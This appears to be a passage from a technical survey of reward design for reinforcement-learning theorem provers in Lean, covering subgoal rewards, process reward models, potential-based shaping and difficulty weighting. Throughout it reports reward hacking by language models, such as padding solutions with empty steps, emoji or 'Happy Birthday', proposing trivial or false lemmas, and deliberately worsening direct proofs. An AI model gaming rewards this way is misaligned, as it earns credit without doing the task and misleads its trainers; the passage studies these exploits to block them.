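Of the lemmas the model proved during training, 37.7% were not in the training set. That figure may overstate how many were new, because the model sometimes proposed a library lemma in different notation. Other proposals were simple but useful. For example, to find the size of a set after adding an element x, the model stated one lemma for the case where x was already in the set and another for the case where it was not, then combined them in one line.

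Most of the improvement came on theorems whose human-written proofs were at most two levels of lemmas deep. A low-difficulty trap would produce this pattern, but so could the model's small size and the depth limit of two that Dong and colleagues set on its proof trees during testing. That limit put many deeper theorems out of reach regardless of what the model had learned. They also observe that the proposed lemmas rarely involved complex ideas, and attribute this partly to the archive, where many human-written lemmas also state basic facts.

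The model improved on unseen theorems, so its lemmas cannot all have become trivial. But a smaller shift toward trivial lemmas could have gone unnoticed, because Dong and colleagues did not publish the lemmas' difficulty in each round or results from a run without the filters.

### Summed step rewards in informal mathematics

The clearest failures of summed credit come from mathematics written in ordinary language. No proof assistant can check those solutions, so researchers train a *process reward model*, a language model that scores each step for correctness. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added such scores to the reward for a correct final answer. To train the reward model, they labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer.

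The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, initially scored 24.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on final answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With step scores added, the score fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and dropped again later.

The model had learned to write steps that were never wrong but did not help solve the problem. One solution opened with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the reward model scored at 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2 but still added to the total reward. Six empty steps at 0.98 each earned more than a correct answer, which was worth 5 points.

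Gao and colleagues also tried obvious fixes on solutions they had padded by hand. Averaging the reward over the number of steps removed much of the gain from padding, but a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times still outscored the original. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step failed on all three kinds of repetition they tested.

They had more success with two other changes. *Clip* replaces a step's score r with

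$$\min(r - \eta,\ 0)$$

where η is a threshold. Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones cost something, so extra steps can never raise the total. The same rule can make long solutions risky, since each step is another chance to lose points. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next one, and gives the last step nothing beyond the reward for the answer. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the score of the first step. A thousand later steps add nothing to the total.

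The two changes stopped the collapse, but the step scores then added little. The small model reached 31.4% with both changes, compared with 30.6% when only final answers were rewarded. Across six models, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points when each model gave its single most likely answer, and from −0.2 to +0.4 at pass@16.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum with the minimum. In their summed version, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones. In the minimum version, a step's credit is

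$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where w is the step with the lowest score. The worst step therefore sets the credit for itself and for everything that led to it.

One example is a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a point, with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Summing the rewards raised the probability of the planning steps and lowered that of the mistaken calculations. Over many problems, this teaches a model to plan and never calculate. Taking the minimum reward instead lowered the probability of every step, most of all the first incorrect one.

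In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 8,000 problems. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training. When credit was the minimum instead of the sum, the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on final answers alone.

Using the minimum step score as the reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the model began to write only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without access to what follows, so it gave a high score to a harmless remark even when that remark was the whole solution. This matches the last row of the earlier table, where an attempt made only of trivial parts has a high minimum.

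Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems stopped this and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one test, AMC23. On the other four, training on step scores, final answers or the mixture gave averages between 45.3% and 46.0%. The evidence that correct answers stabilise training is stronger than the evidence that the mixture produces a better model.

Cheng and colleagues needed known answers for that tenth, whereas a formal prover gets a reliable verdict on every theorem. But subgoal credit is most needed when every attempt at a theorem fails, and then the verdict is the same for all of them, so only the subgoal scores distinguish them. Lean would reject an emoji, but it accepts any true lemma, even one that is irrelevant to the theorem.

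### Rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement-learning researchers met the same problem long before language models. In 1998, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

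Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to a new state s′, the learner receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is here the discount on future rewards, unrelated to the length discount above. Riding towards the goal raises the potential and earns a reward, while riding away costs the same amount, so a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the choice of Φ. They also proved that any other added reward can change them, unless one knows more about the problem.

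With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to

$$\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The theorem requires the potential to be zero once the attempt is over, so the total depends only on the starting state.

Let the potential be the number of lemmas proved so far. Proving five trivial lemmas earns five points, and ending the attempt takes five points away. The 4.75 points from the shortcut become zero, while the attempt at the theorem keeps its 0.02. A programmer who leaves out the final deduction brings the shortcut back in full. (Gao and colleagues' Delta cancels in a similar way but leaves the first step's score in the total, so it limits the incentive without removing it.)

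Even with exact shaping, a prover learns nothing on average from a theorem it never proves. If a run sums the shaping rewards over each attempt, every attempt at a theorem gets the same total, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Crediting each step with the rewards that follow it does not help either. From any state s onward, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), which does not depend on what the model does next, so on average they leave the update unchanged.

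Shaping can speed up learning for methods that judge a step by its immediate reward plus a learned estimate of future reward, because they credit a rise in potential immediately, even before the learner has ever reached the goal.

How much that helps depends on the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal choice would be the value of each state under optimal play, which makes learning easy but requires knowing the answer already. One experiment by Ng and colleagues used a rougher estimate based on subgoals. A program had to cross a grid and pick up four flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential was

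$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to go straight to the goal. If t is 20, each flag raises the potential by 4.

Every flag was on the required route, so the count measured progress. Lemmas that a prover invents may not help prove the theorem, so their count can rise without the prover getting any closer to a proof. A better potential would estimate the chance of finishing the proof from the current state, which a trivial lemma hardly changes. Scores built to resist trivial subgoals face the same problem of estimating how much a lemma helps.

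### Credit for single tactics

Lean reports where a failed proof first goes wrong, so training can also credit individual tactics. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in an accepted proof a score of 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones scored −0.1. They subtracted the group's pass rate from each score and added the result to the usual GRPO advantage only at the tactic's first token, where the model typically chooses a command such as `have` or `apply`.

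When all four attempts in a group fail, valid tactics get −0.05 and the others get −0.1, so the model moves away from the broken tactics faster. Each additional valid tactic in a failed proof adds another penalty, which removes the incentive to add easy steps.

The incentive can return in accepted proofs. When one attempt in four succeeds, each tactic in the successful proof gets an extra 0.75, so starting another tactic earns a bonus that ending the proof does not. In principle this favours padding, but Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable in their run, which used 10,000 training statements and limited proofs to 1,024 tokens.

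They tested the method on two open provers with 7 billion parameters each. Each cell below gives pass@32 and then pass@64.

| Prover and test | Before | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with tactic credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 55.9%, 56.7% | 55.7%, 57.9% | 57.1%, 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 17.2%, 19.1% | 17.4%, 19.0% | 18.6%, 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 54.9%, 57.2% | 55.3%, 57.4% | 56.3%, 57.8% |
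| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 16.8%, 17.7% | 16.8%, 17.6% | 17.6%, 18.5% |

Tactic credit beat ordinary GRPO in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The largest gain was 1.4 points, and repeated evaluations of the same model varied by up to about a point, so the consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than the size of any one of them.

Kim and Yun also tried a version in which each tactic's credit included the scores of later tactics. With STP-Lean, this lowered pass@64 from 59.2% to 57.5% on miniF2F and from 19.0% to 18.6% on ProofNet, but it did not cause the collapse seen with summing in informal mathematics. In another version, they gave all tactics in rejected proofs the same score of −0.1. This changed the results on miniF2F by about a point or less in either direction and lowered them by about a point on ProofNet. Much of the method's benefit therefore does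 not depend on treating valid steps in failed proofs more leniently.

Kim and Yun interpret the scores as a rough form of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the chance that a partial proof can still become a complete one. In their model, this chance rises with each valid tactic and falls to zero at the first error. Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over, and Kim and Yun do not claim that it does. The guarantee requires each state to have a single potential, but they work backwards from the scores of one attempt, so the same starting state can get different potentials. Its potential is −5 if the attempt is an accepted proof with five tactics, −10 if it is an accepted proof with ten, and +0.4 if it is a failed proof of five tactics whose third tactic is the first to fail.

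The assumption that each valid tactic brings the proof closer to completion is also sometimes false. One problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. After training, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a procedure for linear integer arithmetic that cannot prove the remaining goal. Lean accepted all nine substitutions and rejected only the `omega` call. The scoring rule penalised each substitution half as much as the `omega` call, the same penalty it would have given valid steps that came close to a proof.

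## Designing a subgoal reward that trivial subgoals cannot win

If the reward requires a checked proof of the theorem from its subgoals, a model can't earn credit just by proving a trivial subgoal such as x + 0 = x. The model can still exploit this reward in at least five ways, and the table gives an example of each for the theorem 2xy ≤ x² + y².

| Condition for credit | A cheat it blocks | Check |
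|---|---|---|
| The subgoal is true | "Every real number is less than 5", from which any theorem follows | Prove the subgoal, or search for a counterexample |
| The proof uses it | x + 0 = x, next to a proof that never mentions it | Delete the subgoal and see whether Lean still accepts the proof |
| It does not restate the theorem | x² + y² ≥ 2xy | Reduce both statements to a standard form and compare them |
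| No single automatic step proves it | 2xy = xy + xy, which the proof uses once to rewrite a term | Run Lean's automatic tactics on it with a time limit |
| The hardest subgoal is easier than the theorem | "If squares are never negative, then 2xy ≤ x² + y²" | Compare estimates of their difficulty |

Dong and colleagues' filters from 2024 covered only use and restatement.

Applied strictly, the condition on automatic steps would throw out the key subgoal in the opening Lean example, 0 ≤ (x − y)², along with the trivial 2xy = xy + xy. It is better to reward proposing a subgoal separately from proving it. The prover should then get very little credit for proving 0 ≤ (x − y)², which is easy, but a lot for proposing it, because it makes the theorem much easier to prove.

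### Paying for the hardest subgoal

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined most of these conditions into a single score in *Goedel-Code-Prover*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prove in Lean that programs meet their specifications. One theorem states that a program returns the number that appears once in a list where all the others appear twice. Their system's proof has over 130 lines and six lemmas, one of which states that the program's way of counting agrees with the counting function in Lean's library.

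For a theorem G, the model proposes lemmas L₁ to Lₖ and a proof of G from them. The reward for this decomposition is

$$S = v \cdot r$$

The validity factor v is 1 if Lean accepts the proof of G from the lemmas and a tool called quickcheck finds no counterexample to any lemma in up to 1,000 random trials. Otherwise, v is 0.

The factor r measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem. A custom Lean tactic counts the operators in a statement, d. These include logical connectives, quantifiers, arithmetic operations and the constructors of data structures, but not variables or type annotations. A smooth maximum combines the lemmas' counts, and r is the resulting reduction:

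$$\bar d = T \ln \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}, \qquad r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)}\right)$$

The smooth maximum is slightly larger than the largest count, and the constant T controls by how much. In Li and colleagues' example, the theorem has 18 operators and its two subgoals have 7 and 8. The table gives the scores for this and other decompositions with T = 1, assuming each passes the validity gate.

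| Operators in each subgoal | Smooth maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 8.31 | 0.54 |
| 7, 8 and 1 | 8.31 | 0.54 |
| 7, 8 and a hundred subgoals with 1 each | 8.38 | 0.53 |
| 15 and 3 | 15.00 | 0.17 |
| 18 (the theorem restated) | 18.00 | 0 |

Even a hundred trivial subgoals gain nothing under this score. Like the minimum-form credit for reasoning steps, it depends on the hardest part, but it also depends on how that part compares with the theorem, and it requires a proof that connects the two.

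The value of T affects how the score treats extra lemmas, but Li and colleagues don't give the value they used. With T = 5, the original two subgoals score 0.39, and adding the trivial one lowers this to 0.35. A large T discourages padding more, but it also penalises every lemma that a long argument needs. With T close to zero, only the largest lemma counts.

The same score also guides the system after training. The system repeatedly splits the open goal with the most operators and discards any split that fails the validity gate. On the three test sets, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the attempted splits because the theorem did not follow from the lemmas. Quickcheck refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of the runs.

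### Whether fewer operators mean an easier proof

Counting operators takes little compute, but the count is only a proxy for difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still unproved, yet it can be stated with a handful of operators.

In Li and colleagues' data, the proxy seems to separate solved from unsolved problems well. If one picks a solved and an unsolved problem at random from Verina, one of their test sets, the solved one has the lower score before normalisation about 90% of the time (lower means simpler subgoals). But this compares different problems, whereas during training GRPO has to choose between decompositions of the same theorem. Long specifications probably lead to long lemmas and are also harder to prove, so this correlation could appear even if the score were useless for that choice.

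Li and colleagues also computed the reduction ratio for 32 theorems that people had already split into lemmas. It was positive for nine of the 14 theorems about program correctness, including 0.50 for the theorem that merge sort returns a sorted list. It was zero for the other 18 theorems, including ten from mathlib such as Lagrange's theorem on finite groups. A program specification often unfolds into many operators, and a good lemma isolates a small part of it. In pure mathematics, a short theorem can depend on long lemmas. A mathematics prover trained on this ratio would get no reward for many of the decompositions that mathematicians use, and Li and colleagues do not recommend the ratio as a general measure.

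The finished system proved 62% of 427 verification tasks. The best other prover, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8%, though it used a different kind of search and a different amount of computation. On Verina, Li and colleagues swapped parts of the system to find out where the gains came from.

| Model that proposes lemmas | Model that proves them | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini-3-Flash, writing whole proofs | 19.6% |
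| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

Most of the improvement came from simply splitting theorems, since a general-purpose model that never trained on the score already raised the result from 19.6% to 54.4%. Before reinforcement learning, the Goedel model had also trained on about 281,000 examples of decompositions and 151,000 of lemma proofs. Reinforcement learning then added 2.2 points at pass@1, from 26.9% to 29.1%, and 2.7 points at pass@32, from 66.1% to 68.8%. The gains at 10 and 20 samples were 1.1 and 3.2 points. All four gains are positive, but they come from one training run, which Li and colleagues note can't establish statistical significance.

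A subgoal reward that resists trivial lemmas can still pull the model away from finishing proofs. Li and colleagues gave decompositions a graded score but gave proofs of lemmas only 1 or 0. They found that the graded score dominated the updates and the model stopped improving at proving lemmas. They therefore used GRPO only for decompositions and trained the model to prove lemmas by imitating successful proofs.

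### False lemmas that pass a random test

A model could exploit a gap in the validity gate by proposing a false lemma that passes random testing. For example, the lemma that no natural number equals 987,654,321 is false, but a thousand random trials will almost certainly miss the only counterexample. Any theorem follows from a false lemma, and here the proof takes one line. If the lemma counts as three operators, it scores 0.83 on the 18-operator theorem, well above the honest score of 0.54, and it would score higher on a longer theorem.

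The model could never prove this lemma, but it would still get the reward, because the training code computes the score before the model attempts the lemmas. Li and colleagues report no such case, but their reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps, so the model may not have had time to learn the trick. Withholding part of the reward until the prover has proved every lemma would remove the incentive, but it would also reduce the reward for good plans with one lemma that is still too hard to prove.

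*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, uses a language model to check whether lemmas are true. A sketch model first reads a formal theorem with an ordinary written proof and writes a Lean sketch, which is a set of unproved lemmas and a proof of the theorem from them. A second language model then tries to prove or refute each lemma in ordinary mathematical language, and the whole sketch fails if that model finds any lemma false. Chen and colleagues found that this took less compute than refuting lemmas with a formal prover.

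A language model would immediately recognize that 987,654,321 is a number, but it might more easily overlook a peculiarity of Lean. For example, Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so the claim that x/x = 1 for every real x is false at x = 0. The checking model's instructions list several such conventions to look for. Random testing is likely to find this kind of error because zero is among the first values to try. The two checks miss different errors, and running both would take little compute compared with a long proof search.

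### Judging a whole sketch

The reward in *Seed-Prover 1.5* is all or nothing:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N \ge 3,\ S_{\text{FL}} \ge 0 \text{ and } S_{\text{NL}} \ge 0.7 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is the result of Lean's check on the sketch, and S_NL is a language model's rating of its quality. A sketch with ten lemmas earns no more than one with three, so a model has no reason to keep adding them once it has enough.

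The rating begins with grounds for rejection. The judge rejects a sketch if any lemma is false, trivial or circular, or if it omits an assumption it needs. It also rejects what the instructions call "proof by delegation", as in this pattern:

```lean
lemma helper : P := by sorry
lemma wrapper (h : P) : R := by sorry
theorem target : R := wrapper helper
```

The sketch appears to prove R in two parts, but the wrapper has the same conclusion as the theorem and may contain all the difficulty. Because the wrapper also assumes P, a simple test for restatements would miss it. Li and colleagues' score should catch many such cases, since adding an assumption usually makes the wrapper longer than the theorem and brings the reduction to zero.

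If the sketch is not rejected, the judge rates how well its lemmas match a good plan and how useful they are, each out of 10. It then multiplies the weighted average of the two ratings by the share of lemmas that the main proof uses. A sketch rated 9 on both, with one of its four lemmas unused, gets 6.8. The threshold of 0.7 presumably means 7 out of 10, so the one unused lemma would change this sketch's reward from 1 to −1.

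Under its instructions, the judge should treat one-step lemmas more carefully than an automatic filter could. It should reject a tautology or a mechanical rewriting, but not a lemma proved by a short call to a powerful library theorem, so 0 ≤ (x − y)² should pass.

The weak points are the minimum of three lemmas and the judge. If a theorem naturally splits in two, the model has to find a third lemma that looks substantial enough. Chen and colleagues' sample sketch for a 1999 Putnam problem shows how hard it is to separate substantial lemmas from trivial ones. The task is to prove that every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares of polynomials. Two of the five lemmas contain the main steps. One factors the polynomial into a square and a positive part, and the other writes a positive polynomial as a sum of two squares. The remaining three deal with the zero polynomial, multiply out a product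 and change the notation of the result. All three are true and the proof uses them, but they are much easier than the problem.

A model can also learn to write lemmas that get high ratings from the judge without making the theorem easier to prove. Chen and colleagues did not train a sketch model without the rating or without the minimum, so we don't know how much either one helps. Their full system solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, compared with 359 for their Lean prover alone, but it also had a separate model that wrote informal proofs and used a larger search.

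### Counting subgoals after filtering them

A run could instead reward each subgoal and rely on filters to remove the worthless ones. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney et al., 2026) did this for the different task of rewriting existing Lean proofs with a 7-billion-parameter model. One of its objectives is modularity, defined as the number of separate subgoals in the proof that pass three filters.

1. The code converts each subgoal to a standard form, so that renaming variables or reordering assumptions makes no difference. It discards the subgoal if it matches an earlier one or merely wraps the goal it came from.
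2. It discards a subgoal whose proof has two steps or fewer.
3. It keeps a subgoal only if the main proof uses it, or if another subgoal that itself counts uses it. A chain of lemmas that support one another but never reach the theorem therefore earns nothing.

Since the metric is still a sum, any trivial subgoal that gets through the filters raises the score. The filter on proof length looks easy to defeat, because a model can pad a one-line proof to three steps. Testing whether automatic tactics can prove the subgoal would be harder to game, because the result wouldn't depend on how the model wrote its proof.

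Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which a trivial subgoal passes. The theorem states that one system of modal logic, KD45, is at least as strong as another, KD5. The proof has two subgoals. The first, that every axiom of KD5 is an axiom of KD45, is the actual content. The second, that the theorem holds if the first subgoal does, only applies a general library theorem to this case. They count both, although the conclusion of the second is the theorem itself and the filter against wrappers seems meant for such cases. The rule against delegation in *Seed-Prover 1.5* might well have led to a rejection.

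With the best of 16 rewrites for each theorem, training raised the average gain from 0.003 subgoals to 0.143 after three rounds, or about one extra subgoal for every seven theorems, but the gain fell to 0.096 in the fourth. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that some debatable splits remain and that a higher count does not show that the proofs are better for training provers. Their ablations tested the training settings and the information given to the model, but not the filters.

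### Making the proof follow the plan

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward for a narrower purpose, to keep a proof consistent with its plan. The model first plans a proof in ordinary language, with a list of lemmas, and then writes the proof in Lean. Early in reinforcement learning, the finished proofs often departed from the plan, so the team added a reward that penalised this and required every planned lemma to appear in the final proof as a `have` statement.

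The consistency reward prevents a model from writing an impressive plan and ignoring it, but does not test whether the plan is any good. A plan with five trivial lemmas satisfies the requirement if the proof states all five, even if it never uses them, and a plan with no lemmas satisfies it automatically. The reward can also do harm when the plan contains a mistake, because the model has to keep a lemma it should drop. Ren and colleagues limited these risks by using the reward only at the start of training and by basing the main reward on whether Lean accepts the whole proof. They report that enforcing consistency improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps, but give no figures from a run without it.

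None of these four groups published a comparison in which they removed one check and kept the rest, so the case for each check depends on the cheat it blocks, not on a measured gain in theorems proved. The evidence that training a model to decompose proofs is worthwhile in general is stronger. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared lemma-based proving with writing whole proofs, using reinforcement learning for both. The lemma-based approach needed fewer samples and kept improving where ordinary reinforcement learning had plateaued. That result supports lemma-based proving but doesn't show which subgoal reward is best.

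### Why the hardest lemma matters most

The analysis in *Prover Agent* gives a reason to base credit on the hardest subgoal. Like the earlier toy model of proof steps, it treats a theorem as m parts with the same independent chance of success p, so a direct proof takes on the order of

$$p^{-m}$$

attempts. If lemmas divide the parts into groups, the number of attempts depends mainly on the largest group. For a fixed number of lemmas that together cover the same parts, the total is smallest when the groups are as equal as possible.

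With 12 parts and p = 0.5, a direct proof takes 4,096 attempts on average. Three lemmas with four parts each take 16 attempts per lemma, or 48 in all. If one lemma has ten parts and the other two have one each, the total is 1,028. The large lemma accounts for 1,024 of those attempts, so the two small lemmas hardly help, even though they are correct and necessary.

Li and colleagues' smooth maximum is the same calculation on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that each operator in a statement multiplies the number of attempts by e, about 2.72. Subgoals with 7 and 8 operators then need 1,097 and 2,981 attempts, or 4,078 in total. A single subgoal with 8.31 operators would need the same number, and 8.31 is their smooth maximum with T = 1. The constant T therefore measures how quickly proofs get harder as statements get longer, and one could estimate it from a prover's results instead of guessing.

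The result about equal groups rests on strong assumptions. Parts of a real proof differ in difficulty, and a model that misunderstands a problem will tend to fail at several of them together. The analysis also assumes that having the lemmas makes the theorem easier to prove, which isn't true of trivial lemmas. It can't be used to choose the number of lemmas either, because it leaves out the work of stating them and putting them together. In the example, twelve lemmas with one part each would take only 24 attempts by this calculation.

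Adding lemmas helped slightly in *Prover Agent*. With Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover, three lemmas per unsolved problem raised the success rate on miniF2F from 85.7% to 86.5%, which is two more problems out of 244, and the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 20 to 25. The lemma stage also used extra attempts, which may account for some of the gain, although the success rate had largely levelled off before that stage began. The experiments did not vary how evenly the lemmas divided the work.

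Some of these lemmas helped without appearing in the proof. In one case the system proved the special case n = 3 of a problem about all n. With that lemma in view, the model soon thought of induction and completed the proof, while its attempts without lemmas wandered. *Prover Agent* includes a bound for this effect. If the model first picks a strategy and then succeeds with probability at least r, its chance of success in one attempt is at least

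$$r\, e^{-H_0 + I}$$

where H₀ is the model's initial uncertainty about the strategy, measured as entropy, and I is the information that the lemmas give about which one to choose. With eight equally likely strategies and no lemmas, the bound is r/8. Lemmas that narrow the choice to two raise it to r/2.

A rule that rewards only lemmas used in the final proof gives nothing for special cases that the proof doesn't use. This is probably right for a training reward. A model can generate unlimited special cases of a theorem, most of them easy, so rewarding them would again let it earn reward from trivial subgoals. The model can still benefit from exploring special cases, because the reward for proving the theorem applies to the whole attempt.

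### Measuring whether the subgoals help

Operator counts and judge ratings are guesses about difficulty, but a training run can measure it by having the prover attempt the subgoals. The table shows how many attempts each plan would need on average if the prover works on one statement at a time until it succeeds. It uses the success rates from the earlier comparison of lemma rewards, where the model proves the theorem directly in 2% of attempts.

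| Plan | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Prove the theorem directly | 50 |
| Three useful lemmas (90%, 50%, 20%), then the theorem from them (50%) | 10 |
| The same, with five trivial lemmas (95% each) | 15 |
| Five trivial lemmas, then the theorem | 55 |
| A restatement of the theorem, then the theorem | 51 |

A reward for reducing the number of proof attempts would penalise trivial lemmas and restatements without a special filter, because both add more attempts than they save. A false lemma can never be proved, so it would require infinitely many attempts. A one-step lemma such as 0 ≤ (x − y)² earns a high reward if it makes the theorem easy to prove, which removes the conflict over whether to penalise lemmas that can be proved automatically.

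Ren and colleagues used a rough version of this test to choose data. To prepare their model for reinforcement learning, they collected problems that a 7-billion-parameter prover could not solve directly, although it had proved every subgoal in a larger model's plan. A plan of trivial lemmas would not qualify, because the prover would still have to prove the hard part. This produced only hundreds of examples.

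*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) scores plans by measured success. For each theorem, it keeps a plan fixed, runs several fresh proof searches, and records how many succeed and how long the resulting proofs are. Rewarding success alone would favour a plan that spells out the entire proof, so the method adds a penalty that encourages each level of the plan to compress the one below it. The top level then has to express an idea rather than list tactics.

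The main drawback is that measuring success rates takes a lot of compute. If a plan's true success rate is 25%, eight searches will measure it with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect small differences between plans. For the hardest theorems, every search may fail, and all plans then look equally bad. It makes sense to run the quick checks on truth, use and restatement first, and to run proof searches only on the plans that pass. The measurements also depend on the prover. If the same model proposes plans and carries them out, and its reward is the improvement over direct proof, it can increase its reward by getting worse at direct proof. Measuring both success rates with a frozen copy of the prover avoids this, but the copy needs occasional updates because lemmas that were hard at the start of training may be trivial by the end.

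## Choosing and weighting accepted proofs by difficulty

After a round of sampling, most of the accepted proofs are of easy statements. The people running the training can still choose which accepted proofs to train on and how much weight to give each one.

Suppose that in the earlier example of 100 statements with 16 attempts at each, 20 of the 30 unsolved statements had been of medium difficulty instead.

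| Statements | Number | Accepted proofs of each | Different proofs of each | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 15 | 8 | 94% |
| Medium | 20 | 6 | 5 | 38% |
| Hard | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Unsolved | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

For each statement, let c be the number of accepted proofs, d the number left after removing duplicates, and p the pass rate. Each rule below gives a statement a total weight, divided equally among its d remaining proofs. The last three columns show each group's share of the training signal.

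| Rule | Weight of a statement | Proofs used | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $c$ | 1,030 | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Remove duplicates | $d$ | 590 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Keep at most four proofs | $\min(d, 4)$ | 330 | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Keep one proof | $\min(d, 1)$ | 90 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Weight each proof by 1/d | $d \cdot \frac{1}{d} = 1$ | 590 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
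| Weight by failure rate | $1 - p$ | 590 | 15% | 49% | 37% |
| Drop statements with p above ½, weight the rest equally | $1$ or $0$ | 110 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Confidence-limiting loss, N = 4 | $F(4, p)$ | 590 | 0.3% | 49% | 51% |
| Confidence-limiting loss, N = 16 | $F(16, p)$ | 590 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The function F comes from a modified training loss, explained below. Under the first five rules, easy statements get at least two thirds of the signal, because 60 of the 90 solved statements are easy. Only a rule that treats easy statements differently from hard ones can reduce that share.

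### Duplicates, caps and inverse weights

Comparing the text of two proofs misses copies that differ only in variable names. A stricter test removes names and constants and compares the remaining sequence of tactics. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Pythagoras-Prover* to find training proofs that matched benchmark proofs. To remove duplicate statements, they compared numerical representations of the text and dropped one of any pair that was too similar. A strict test can also discard proofs that differ in substance. Two `nlinarith` calls with different hints may look identical once the names are gone, although the hints can be the whole idea of the proof.

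It is best to remove duplicates before applying a cap. *Goedel-Prover* keeps one accepted proof per statement, picked at random, which favours whichever proof the model writes most often. If the 15 accepted proofs of an easy statement are eight copies of one proof and seven other distinct proofs, a random pick returns the repeated proof 53% of the time, compared with 12.5% once duplicates are removed.

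Keeping one proof per statement loses little when there are plenty of statements. By its last round, Goedel-Prover had solved about 928,000 of the 1.64 million statements its team had translated into Lean with software, so one proof of each still made a large training set. Goedel-Prover also found that accuracy kept improving with training on more statements. With only a few thousand statements, the same limit could leave too little training data.

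Weighting each proof by $1/d$ gives the same shares as keeping one proof per statement, but the model trains on every different proof. In the example, this takes 590 training examples per pass instead of 90, and 480 of them are still proofs of easy statements. The single proof of a hard statement also counts eight times as much as any proof of an easy one, so if it is badly padded, the model learns that padding more strongly. A compromise is to weight each proof by $1/\sqrt{d}$, which gives shares of 76%, 20% and 4%, from easy to hard.

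More weight also can't supply a second proof of a hard statement. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, dealt with this by sampling more. They worked with solutions in ordinary language, where a program checks only the final answer. In one widely used dataset, built by sampling each problem equally often, they found no new solutions for 51% of the hardest problems. They tried two alternatives:

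- keep sampling until every problem has 40 correct solutions
- make the number of correct solutions proportional to the failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest

Each produced about 590,000 examples, and across six benchmarks both did better than the same number of examples from equal sampling. The drawback is the amount of sampling required. In the example here, four accepted proofs take 64 attempts on average for a hard statement and between four and five for an easy one. Tong and colleagues therefore capped the attempts per problem and kept whatever they had found by then.

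### Dropping statements the model already proves

Many projects leave easy statements out of a prover's training. Xin and colleagues removed those that a quick deterministic search could prove. *Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) drops simple theorems before fine-tuning, then uses a language model to select the hardest problems for reinforcement learning. *Aristotle* (2025) trains on proofs found by search and "filtered by measures of nontriviality".

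The Goedel-Prover team tested how strict such a filter should be by training their fine-tuned model with GRPO on four sets of statements with different pass-rate limits. They used 16 attempts per statement.

| Highest pass rate allowed | Statements | miniF2F problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30,000 | 58.2% |
| 50% | 62,000 | 60.4% |
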